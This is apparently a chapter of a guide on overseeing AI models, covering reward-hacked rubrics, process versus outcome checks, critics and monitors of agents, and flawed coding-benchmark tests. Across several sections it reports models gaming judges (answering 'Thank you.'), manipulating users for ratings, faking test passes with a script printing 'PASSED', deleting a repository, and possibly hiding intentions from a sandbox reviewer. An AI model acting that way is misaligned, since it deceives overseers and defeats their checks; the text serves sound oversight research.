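1. Add checks for what must be absent. The rubric already rejects harmful advice and any suggestion to wait, and in training such a failure should set the reward to zero. It also needs penalties for false statements, self-praise and material that delays the call for help. A penalty of 0.3 for padding won't deter a model that can earn 0.7 by listing every symptom it knows, so the weights have to make padding a bad bargain. Since the evidence on this is only correlational, a short run with and without the penalties is worth its cost.

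2. Hold back an independent judge, preferably a strong model from another developer. It should grade the same answers once with the rubric and once without it. A physician should also read a sample, because AI judges can share blind spots.

3. Watch for the scores parting. Every 25 to 50 steps, the trainer can compare them on the same few hundred questions. If the training score rises while the independent judge's rubric score stalls, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. If both rubric scores rise while the rating without a rubric falls, the rubric is probably missing something. One dip may be noise, but a gap that widens over several checkpoints is a reason to stop.

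4. Revise the rubric and resume from the last good checkpoint. If the judge gave credit wrongly, the author can split the criterion or switch to a better judge. If the rubric has a gap, comparing answers from before and after the decline should suggest the missing criterion. Each revision brings some of the independent judge's preferences into the reward, so the final comparison needs new questions and ideally a judge that had no part in the revisions.

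## Checking the steps or only the result

The rubrics discussed so far grade finished answers. When a model takes many steps to reach its answer, the overseer can check the steps as well. This covers more of the model's behavior, but each extra verdict is another chance for the judge to be wrong. If a single flag leads to rejection, false alarms add up over a long record just as they do over a long list of criteria.

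### Outcome checks and process checks

An outcome check examines only the final result, while a process check judges a step along the way. In mathematics, an outcome check can compare the model's answer with the known one. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the two checks disagree. In the problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model worked out that he uses 6 masks a day, wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", and doubled the number to get 12. The answer is correct, so it passes an outcome check, but a process check would flag the nonsensical sentence.

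An agent is a model that carries out a task through many actions. Its record alternates between actions $a_t$ and observations $o_t$, which are whatever its tools or surroundings return:

$$\tau = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}, o_{T-1}, a_T).$$

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses an outcome reward that depends on whether the final answer is correct, and a process reward that combines scores for what the agent produced along the way. Two records can have the same outcome reward but very different process rewards.

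Suppose the assistant in the chest-pain example reads the person's health record, finds the nearest emergency department and calls an ambulance. An outcome check would show whether the ambulance went to the right address, but only a process check would show that the assistant had also emailed the health record to a stranger. A wrong step in mathematics usually makes the answer wrong, but an agent's bad step can leave the result intact or even improve it. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant that gets higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

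### The comparison in mathematics

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. To train a model on outcomes, they had it write 96 solutions to each problem, trained it on those with the right final answer, and repeated the cycle. They trained a second model to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a trained judge chose among them. They trained the outcome judge on whether final answers were correct, and the process judge on human labels for individual steps.

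The last column of the table gives the share of correct-answer solutions in which human annotators found at least one wrong step.

| Model trained on | Choice among solutions | Wrong answers | Wrong steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | outcome judge | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | outcome judge | 14.8% | 4.4% |
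| Human solutions | process judge | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers gave nearly as many right answers as training on full solutions and required far less human writing. But more of its right answers rested on faulty steps, 19.8% compared with 11.4%. The size of that difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The figures are 7.9% and 4.8% if both annotators had to find an error, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough.

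The outcome judge reduced faulty steps almost as much as the process judge, although it was trained only on final answers. Its verdicts on steps matched the human step labels 85% of the time but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics.

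Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), found a clearer advantage for process checks on a harder set of problems called MATH. Human annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The team trained a process judge, built on GPT-4, on these labels. It scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. When choosing among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. It beat an outcome judge at every number of solutions tested. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process judge reached 72.9%, the outcome judge 63.8% and a majority vote 61.3%.

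The two judges had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison with smaller judges that all trained on the same solutions. The large process judge supplied the labels in place of people. Small judges trained on step labels did better than those trained only on whole-solution labels, regardless of the amount of data. But whole-solution labels from the large judge worked noticeably better than labels from an automatic comparison of final answers, because the large judge rejected solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. Some of the apparent benefit of checking steps therefore comes from rejecting such solutions.

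Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the earlier study by Uesato and colleagues, which had fewer than 10,000 step labels, to the amount of step-level feedback. The difficulty of the problems probably matters too. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so a judge learns little from being told that a solution is wrong and much more from being told where it went wrong.

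The choice of solutions to label also made a large difference. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators solutions that their current judge rated highly but that reached the wrong answer, since the judge had to be wrong about at least one step in each. They estimate that randomly chosen solutions would require about 2.6 times as many labels for the same result.

### Step rewards since 2025

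Lightman and colleagues used their judges only to choose among solutions. Using step verdicts as a training reward is riskier. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why the Chinese company DeepSeek abandoned the idea while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and concluded that using a model to score steps leads to reward hacking. In *Stop Summation* (2025), for example, a model learned to answer mathematics problems with "Thank you.", which its process judge scored highly.

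Process judges also make the less obvious mistake of giving too much credit to steps that are plausible but wrong, as *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes. The paper argues that this does more harm than undervaluing a good step, because a search or a training run may then build on the wrong step.

Human step labels are expensive. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes nearly all the later work as an attempt to do without them. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from a program that checks formal proofs. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small judge to write a verdict on each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. Only the prediction is rewarded. After training on 3,200 solutions, the judge scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps, and beat every other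 trained process judge in the comparison. This supports the earlier finding that a judge can learn to check steps from outcomes alone.

Better answers don't always come with better reasoning. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model on GSM8K with several rewards. Rewarding only the steps gave 63.7% correct answers, compared with 53.8% for rewarding only the outcome. But when they examined 45 solutions for each reward, the reasoning was logically sound in 10 after step rewards and 18 after outcome rewards. A mix of 90% steps and 10% outcome gave 61.1% correct answers and sound reasoning in 27 of the 45. The step reward was the share of calculations that matched a reference solution, so a model could earn it for correct calculations without connecting them into an argument. Mixing the two rewards doesn't guarantee improvement, since 10% steps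 and 90% outcome gave only 49.3% correct answers.

Step rewards have a stronger case when an agent's task is long. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) points out that a reward given only at the end leaves most of an agent's turns without feedback. Its reward for a step adds the average of $m$ verdicts $r_i$ on that step to the outcome $o$:

$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i.$$

Recent results mostly favor such a combination. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with step rewards scored 78.7% and 64.8% on two benchmarks. It beat an agent trained on outcomes alone, whose reward stopped rising after about 200 training steps. *ProCAP* (2026) reports that its step rewards beat outcome-only training on three agent benchmarks, with models of two sizes. Its judge assesses whether each turn follows the instructions, adapts to what has happened and makes progress.

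*AttnSR* (2026) found that the benefit of step rewards depended on which steps were rewarded, not on the total reward over the task. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable but sparse, and step rewards as dense but open to bias. The sensible default for long tasks is therefore to add step rewards to a reward for the verified outcome, and to check that outcomes improve as step scores rise.

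### How much of the record to show a critic

An agent's reviewer can read every step or look only at what the agent has changed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, which tested 17 verification designs. They tested seven coding models on command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench and software issues from SWE-bench Verified, and planned three runs per task for each model and design.

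In four of the designs, a separate model acted as critic. It started with the task but not the agent's conversation. It could run its own tests in the agent's workspace but could not change the work. The agent then revised the work in response to the critic's findings. Some critics received only the changes, while others also received the full record of the agent's actions. Some worked from the task alone, while others also used the agent's claims and assumptions as a guide. The table gives the change in the percentage of tasks solved, compared with no added verification.

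| Critic saw | Guided by | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | task | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes | task and agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Whole record | task | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Whole record | task and agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

All four designs helped on average, but neither the whole record nor the changes alone was consistently better. The whole record added about 2.5 points on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, it added a point when the critic also used the agent's claims, but lowered the score by 2.7 points when the critic worked from the task alone. On 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game, human raters preferred the work produced with changes-only review. Critics that read the whole record also cost 29% to 43% more on the two coding benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default.

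The evidence on whether to give the critic the agent's claims is weaker. Critics working from the task alone did better in three of the four comparisons, but by no more than 1.5 points. One of those differences is also doubtful because the two designs had different baselines. On Terminal-Bench, the changes-only critic ended at 62.7% of tasks solved with the agent's claims and 62.0% without them. With only 31 Terminal-Bench tasks, gaps this small could easily be noise.

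A separate critic was better value than making the agent check itself. Some self-checking designs rejected the agent's work when it tried to finish and told it to continue, which raised total cost by about 50% to 75%. The best of these gained 6.0 and 6.2 points on the two benchmarks. The separate critic gained about as much or more, and raised the cost by at most 25%.

The critics often succeeded by trying something the agent had not. In one task, an agent wrote a pattern to find dates in log files and declared it finished. The critic tested a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. Reading more of the agent's reasoning might not have revealed the error, because the agent had never considered that case. Extra checking can also do damage. One agent that had been told to verify its work deleted a repository to prepare another test and lost a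 part it needed.

All these figures measure whether the final work was good. They don't show how well a critic that sees only the changes would detect an agent reading a private file or sending data elsewhere, since neither action has to leave a trace in the work.

### People reading an agent's steps

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how people check an agent that browses the web (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). In each of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a system that displays the agent's plan, actions and screenshots.

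In the first study, participants ran tasks themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the child's price, so it estimated it. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Several said the record was too long and repetitive to follow.

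The second study tried three shorter displays of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process, a written summary linked its statements to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized 39% of wrong results and 92% of correct ones with the flowchart, 52% and 83% with the summary, and 65% and 100% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

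The participants' explanations are more informative than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Process judges similarly tend to give credit for plausible steps. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price there.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant evidence. Participants who correctly identified a wrong result took 230 seconds on average with this display and 271 with the ordinary one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% without it, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting correct results that people using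 the ordinary display had rejected.

Participants who accepted a wrong result were more confident with the new display, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The study is too small to establish the size of any of these effects, but the design suggests a cause. A display like this makes the agent's claims easier to find but no more reliable, because the annotations are based on the agent's own account. When the agent wrongly reported a requirement as met, that requirement got a green check mark.

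### Correct steps from a faulty input

A process can also be flawless and still start from bad data. In *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery*, Kim (2026) gave 16 separate sessions of Claude Opus 5 the same research task. Each agent had up to a week to search a database of 12,499 porous crystals for the one that could store the most methane. Eight agents, chosen at random, had to pass seven checks, including a fresh run of the calculation behind their main result. The other eight received the same scientific standards only as guidance.

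The agents carried out the required checks. All eight in the checked group reproduced their main result from their saved files, compared with one of eight in the unchecked group. But 15 of the 16 agents named the same crystal as the best, and its database entry was faulty. Whoever prepared the entry had removed the crystal's negatively charged ions along with the solvent, so the simulation treated the empty space as room for methane. The sixteenth agent avoided the error only because it never examined that entry.

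Repeating the calculation could not reveal the problem, because the new run used the same faulty file. At least ten agents noted something odd about the crystal, such as its very low density, but they took it as an explanation for the excellent result. One agent in the checked group worked out that the copper atoms had a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file. Comparing the winning entry with the published crystal structure reveals the problem, because the published structure includes the missing ions.

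Kim states that the design had "essentially no power" to detect an improvement when nearly every agent made the same error, so the experiment is not evidence that enforced checks are useless for reaching correct conclusions. All eight unchecked agents chose the faulty entry. For the difference to be significant at the 5% level, at least five of the eight checked agents would have had to choose a valid one, but only one did. The checks may also have taken effort away from exploration, though the observed difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.14$).

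### Review at consequential points

It is impractical for people to read every step of every task, and asking them to approve every step can be counterproductive. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, and it needs a person's approval for anything else. Some users got tired of the requests and turned the restrictions off, or allowed every command that began with "python".

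Auto-review replaces the person with a second AI agent, which examines only the actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. It considers what the user wanted, the security rules and the likely effects. OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

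In tests with artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped what the user wanted, such as by weakening security settings. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by three kinds of attack that hide malicious instructions in outside content. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The false-alarm rate is therefore about 1% only if the users were right to approve those requests. OpenAI notes that people sometimes approve commands they don't fully understand.

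These catch rates apply only to actions that reach the reviewer. If a third of an agent's harmful actions happened inside the sandbox, a reviewer that caught 90% of the rest would catch only 60% overall. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

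The sandbox boundary is also only a rough guide to which actions are consequential. Most of the 720 boundary crossings were probably routine, such as fetching a web page, while an agent could delete a week of unsaved work inside the permitted folder without triggering a review. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues for placing checkpoints before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, or where someone other than the user is affected. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents it examined, only six gave clear information on where checkpoints are placed, compared with 37 for records of what the agent did. Developers may have controls they don't describe publicly, but outsiders often can't tell where an agent has to stop.

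Adding more actions to each review is a poor substitute for choosing the right ones. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* that model judges rejected both good and bad plans more often when they read longer stretches of planned actions.

### When to check steps, results or checkpoints

Checking the result is enough when the check is reliable and covers everything that matters, which is close to the rule Uesato and colleagues suggest. Any harm the agent could do along the way must also show up in the result. A program written in an isolated environment and tested thoroughly may meet these conditions, but an agent with access to somebody's email does not.

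Checking steps is worth the effort when the steps matter in themselves, as in teaching, or when a good result could come from bad conduct. It also helps when nobody can check the result directly, or when training on a long task requires knowing which actions helped. In all these cases, the judge has to know what a good step looks like and needs evidence other than the agent's own account. The judge should also check the inputs, because correct steps applied to wrong data can produce a wrong result.

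Checkpoints work best when a few recognizable actions could cause most of the damage and would be hard to undo. The overseer must be able to tolerate the delay, and should also review a random sample of the actions that don't go through a checkpoint.

The chest-pain assistant that can act needs checks on both its steps and its results. It should stop for review before sending the health record anywhere except to the emergency service. It should be able to call an ambulance without approval, because a delay could be fatal and an unnecessary call does much less harm. Afterwards, an outcome check can confirm that the ambulance went to the right address. A reviewer should read the full record of every case where something went wrong and of a random sample of the others, and check the assistant's address and emergency number against an independent source.

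## Writing tests for code that a model produced

When a model writes code, checking the result can be very reliable, because a program can run the code and compare what it does with what it should do. But audits from 2026 found that the tests in well-known coding benchmarks often reject correct code, and that they also pass incomplete code.

### How tests grade a change

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues, grades a model's patch with hidden tests. Some failed before the original developer fixed the issue and passed afterwards. The others are regression tests, which passed both before and after the fix and show whether the patch has broken existing behavior. The patch must pass every test, so each additional test can add to the chance of rejecting a correct patch.

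The tests come from the pull request that the original developer submitted to fix the issue. The developer wrote them to confirm that particular fix, but a benchmark needs them to accept every correct fix and reject every incorrect one, which is harder.

Suppose a model writes a function for the chest-pain assistant that returns a given country's emergency number. A test that accepts only 999 for the United Kingdom rejects a correct function that returns 112, which also works there. Tests that try only the United Kingdom pass a function that stores 000 as an integer and so returns 0 for Australia.

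### Tests that reject correct solutions

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that o3, one of the company's older models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they found. The tests or the description had serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the flaw was what OpenAI called narrow tests, which enforced implementation details that the task never stated. In 18.8%, it was wide tests, which checked for functions that the task never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

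The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of the code's structure. The issue asks for these diagrams to show variables' types where the code declares them. The original developer did this with a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If a patch puts the same logic anywhere else, the import fails and the patch counts as wrong, even if its diagrams are correct.

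The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p.$$

The reported issue is that the function misses the root $x = 0$ when $a$ is divisible by $p$, as with $x^5 \equiv 289 \pmod{17}$, since $289 = 17^2$. But the original pull request also fixed two other issues and made the function work when $p$ is not prime. The tests cover all three fixes, so a model that only adds the missing root resolves the reported issue but still fails the tests.

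The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose these tasks for o3's repeated failures, and tests that reject correct solutions are one reason a model keeps failing. The audit found flaws in 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and left 362 tasks unexamined.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have over-strict tests, meaning tests that some reasonable correct fix would fail. Two AI models from different companies read each task's description and tests, and the researchers flagged a task only if both models concluded that its tests were over-strict. They flagged 23% of the tasks. On 206 tasks where the answer was already known, the method flagged 89% of those with over-strict tests and 4% of those without. These 206 were clear cases, so the method probably makes more mistakes on borderline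 ones.

Aggarwal and Hu also tested the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks and reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed. However, looser tests can accept bad patches. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected missed a related case that the original test had covered. Looser tests raised the scores of the top 30 systems by 33 to 60 tasks each, so these gains are an upper limit on how many tasks each system solved correctly but failed because the tests were too strict.

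A model can pass an over-strict test because it remembers the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated almost impossible in the audit. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. On such a task, a pass may be evidence that the model saw the project's later code during training, and a model working only from the description would look worse.

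### Tests that pass incomplete solutions

SWE-bench Verified's tests also pass some incorrect patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for the benchmark and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One Django task required a patch to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password. Twenty-five patches passed it without converting the password to text, so they would fail on a numeric one. A stronger test tries a numeric password, but its fairness is debatable because the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords. The stronger test is too broad if nobody uses them, and the original tests were too weak if some users do.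 Which is true depends on what the software is for, and you can't determine that from the code.

Yu and colleagues read through their results and found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict because they enforced details of the original fix. They revised those tests by hand. Leaving these tasks out lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15%. The number also depends on how thorough the added tests are. *UTBoost* (2025) had already added tests to the same benchmark and found 169 wrongly accepted patches, but its tests reject only 105 of the 11,041 patches that Yu and colleagues collected.

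OpenAI's February audit recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks that are longer and more detailed. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%.

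Engineers named low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The filter checked models' attempts for signs of trouble, and a task that accepts every attempt may show few of them.

Between the two audits, OpenAI renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The new name for wide tests places the fault in the description, which is often easier to fix. Testing whether `nthroot_mod` works when $p$ is not prime is reasonable, as long as the description includes that requirement. In other tasks, the description and the test contradict each other. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description called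 for one space and the hidden test required two.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, have since repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. About half of these 480 tasks had faults in the grading setup or the software environment rather than in the tests. In 141 tasks, the tests required something that the description didn't state, and the team repaired 119 of these, usually by adding a short statement. In 34 tasks, the tests checked too little or checked incidental details, and the team discarded 33 of them because its engineers did not write new tests. In one discarded task, a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. The best system solves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

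### Why line coverage is a poor target

People often respond to weak tests by requiring them to run more of the code. Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable statements that run during the tests. It is easy to measure, but a statement can run without any test checking what it did. For example, if the function for emergency numbers is a single table lookup, one call for the United Kingdom would run every line and leave every other country unchecked.

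Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, found an extreme case in Jaxen, a Java library for searching structured documents. One test fed a parser a list of inputs, which ran 83% of the parser's statements, but it checked none of the results. The test would have passed even if the parser had returned the wrong output.

They proposed a stricter measure. Let $S$ be the set of statements that tests could run, $E$ those that they do run, and $C$ those that influence a value that a test compares with an expectation. Then

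$$\text{line coverage} = \frac{|E|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{checked coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|S|}.$$

A program finds $C$ by recording one run of the tests and tracing each compared value back to the statements that produced it. The Jaxen test has a checked coverage of zero. Across seven open-source projects, line coverage averaged 67% and checked coverage 43%, although part of that gap comes from operations that the program couldn't trace. Checked coverage can also mislead, because adding one check that the Jaxen parser returns anything at all raises it from zero to 65%, and the parser could still return a wrong result. The measure therefore detects missing comparisons better than weak ones.

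Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested whether test suites with higher coverage find more faults. They built 31,000 suites by randomly selecting from the existing tests of five large Java programs, then ran them on mutants, which are copies of a program with one small deliberate error, such as a reversed condition. Suites with higher coverage generally detected more mutants, but largely because they contained more tests. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for the date library Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents. They concluded that low coverage helps locate code that needs more tests, but that high coverage does not show the tests are good.

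This result does not carry over directly to tests that AI models write. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the comparison with more than 100,000 tests from 11 models and found little evidence that the size of a suite explains the correlation. Some kinds of coverage were a useful guide when the models had correct code to work from and the tests were meant to catch later mistakes, but coverage was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug. That is the usual situation when a model writes both the code and its tests, and a test based on faulty code can record the wrong output as the expected one.

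Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often tests fail in this way when models write both the code and the tests. A test $t$ triggers a fault if the faulty program $f$ gives a different output from a correct program $p$. It detects the fault if, in addition, the output differs from what the test expects:

$$\text{output}(f,t) \neq \text{output}(p,t) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{output}(f,t) \neq \text{expected}(t).$$

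In a study by Hamidi and colleagues, test suites that reached the maximum line coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, but suites chosen for coverage detected only about 1% to 2%. The faulty code produced wrong output, and the tests still passed. These rates don't apply to bugs in general, because the researchers removed the easy faults and kept only the hardest one for each task. Having the models write the expected results from the task description instead of the code improved detection by only about 6.6% on average.

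### Coverage of data records

A measure of coverage can also rise without affecting the decision it is supposed to support, as a case from September 2026 shows. *Empty Intersection* (Jeon, 2026) studies a production system whose checks relied on data the system had generated itself. Jeon had earlier recommended labelling every record by its origin, so that checks could not treat generated data as observations. The original three labels could cover 36.1% of the system's 194,620 records, and adding a fourth raised this to 98.4%.

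Neither of the system's two verification decisions changed. Together they read only 32 records, all of which the original labels already covered. One of the decisions was supposed to verify 45 new records, but it read eight others and reported success. When Jeon restricted both decisions to observed data, they went from "pass" to "undetermined", because none of the 194,620 records was an observation.

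The study covers one system and two decisions and tests recommendations from Jeon's own earlier work, so it can't show how common the problem is. Jeon also didn't examine whether the new labels help with other decisions. But the same problem can happen with software tests. A hundred new tests of code that a patch doesn't affect will raise line coverage without helping anyone decide whether to accept the patch.

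### Tying tests to requirements

Someone who has to accept or reject a model's code can build the tests from a list of requirements and then test the tests.

1. Write the requirements before reading the model's code. Otherwise it is easy to take what the code does for what it should do.

2. Tie each test to a requirement. Aggarwal and Hu's instructions to their judges work for people too. List every name, value, order and message that the test requires, and mark each as stated in the task, settled by the project's conventions, or open. For each open item, try to describe a reasonable correct solution that would fail.

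3. Resolve the open items. Dan and colleagues added the missing requirement to the description and never loosened a test to fit, because a weaker test changes what a benchmark measures. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, repaired tests as well. In one task, the tests enforced a particular way of storing text, and three model-written patches passed after the repair. A team that tests its own software can ask whether users need the behavior. If they do, the task should state it, and if they don't, the test should allow alternatives.

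4. Run several correct solutions. The original fix is weak evidence, because its developer wrote the tests around it. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer solve each task with a rewritten description from that text alone, and released the task only if the solution passed. When capable models keep failing a test in the same way, someone should read the test before blaming the models.

5. Run faulty solutions. The unpatched code must fail, and so should patches that look right but contain a mistake. Yu and colleagues measured the value of this step by counting the tasks where their tests caught at least one patch that had previously passed. Their initial tests did so in 190 tasks, and extra tests for lines that had not run raised the number to 198. Tests aimed at plausible faulty patches raised it to 251. After loosening any test, run the faulty solutions again.

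6. Look for requirements that no test reaches. Lines that never run are a useful clue, but line coverage can't reveal a requirement that the model forgot, because there is no code for it. The only way to find such a gap is to go down the list of requirements and look for a test of each one. If no test can express a requirement, such as that colleagues should be able to understand the code, it is a matter for a reviewer's comments.

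7. Run the final tests on a clean copy of the project. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could pass the original SWE-Bench Pro without changing any of the project's code, by replacing the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED".

For the function that returns emergency numbers, the list might look like this.

| Requirement | Test | Correct solution that must pass | Faulty solution that must fail |
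|---|---|---|---|
| The number works in the given country | Accept 999 or 112 for the United Kingdom, and only 000 for Australia | Returns 112 for the United Kingdom | Stores 000 as an integer and returns 0 |
| The function never guesses | Give it a country that isn't in the table and check that it returns no number | Reports the problem in its own words | Returns 911 for every unknown country |
| The function works without an internet connection | Switch off the network and repeat the other tests | Reads the numbers from a local file | Looks up each number online |

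A model could easily overlook the requirement to work offline, and a function that looks up numbers online would pass the other two tests with every line covered. Testing two countries also isn't enough to show that the numbers work. Since the function is short and a wrong number could be fatal, it makes sense to compare every entry in the table with an independent official list.

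## Reviewing code changes: how much to read and how much to report

Tests miss faults that nobody thought to test for, so software teams also have a reviewer read each change before accepting it. The reviewer is now often an AI model. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from March 2026, Copilot does more than one in five code reviews on GitHub.

A thorough review can mean reading a lot of the codebase or reporting a lot of findings. These are separate choices, and reading more can lead to fewer reports. Suppose a model changes the function that looks up emergency numbers so that it returns nothing for an unknown country. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines may warn that other parts of the program could crash. A reviewer that can open the other files may find that they all handle a missing number, and drop the warning. Or it may find one screen that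 would show a blank space instead of a number, and report that bug.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its coding agent, Codex. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't see how the change affects code elsewhere.

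OpenAI had experienced software engineers judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for review improved the results further. Because OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

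Depending on its instructions, the reviewer can report only the most critical and certain faults or as many findings as possible. Reporting more raises recall, the share of bugs it catches, but lowers precision, the share of its comments that are right. OpenAI chose to give up some recall for higher precision because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time.

The company's reasoning fits in a formula. Let $p$ be the probability that a comment is right, $S$ the cost it saves if it is, $V$ the cost of checking it, and $F$ the further damage if it is wrong. The comment's expected value is

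$$pS - V - (1-p)F,$$

so it is worth posting if

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}.$$

If checking a review comment takes more effort than the comment would save, it isn't worth reporting, however likely it is to be correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

Programmers can need a long time to check review comments even on their own code. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, recalled dismissing comments from Codex as wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that they were right.

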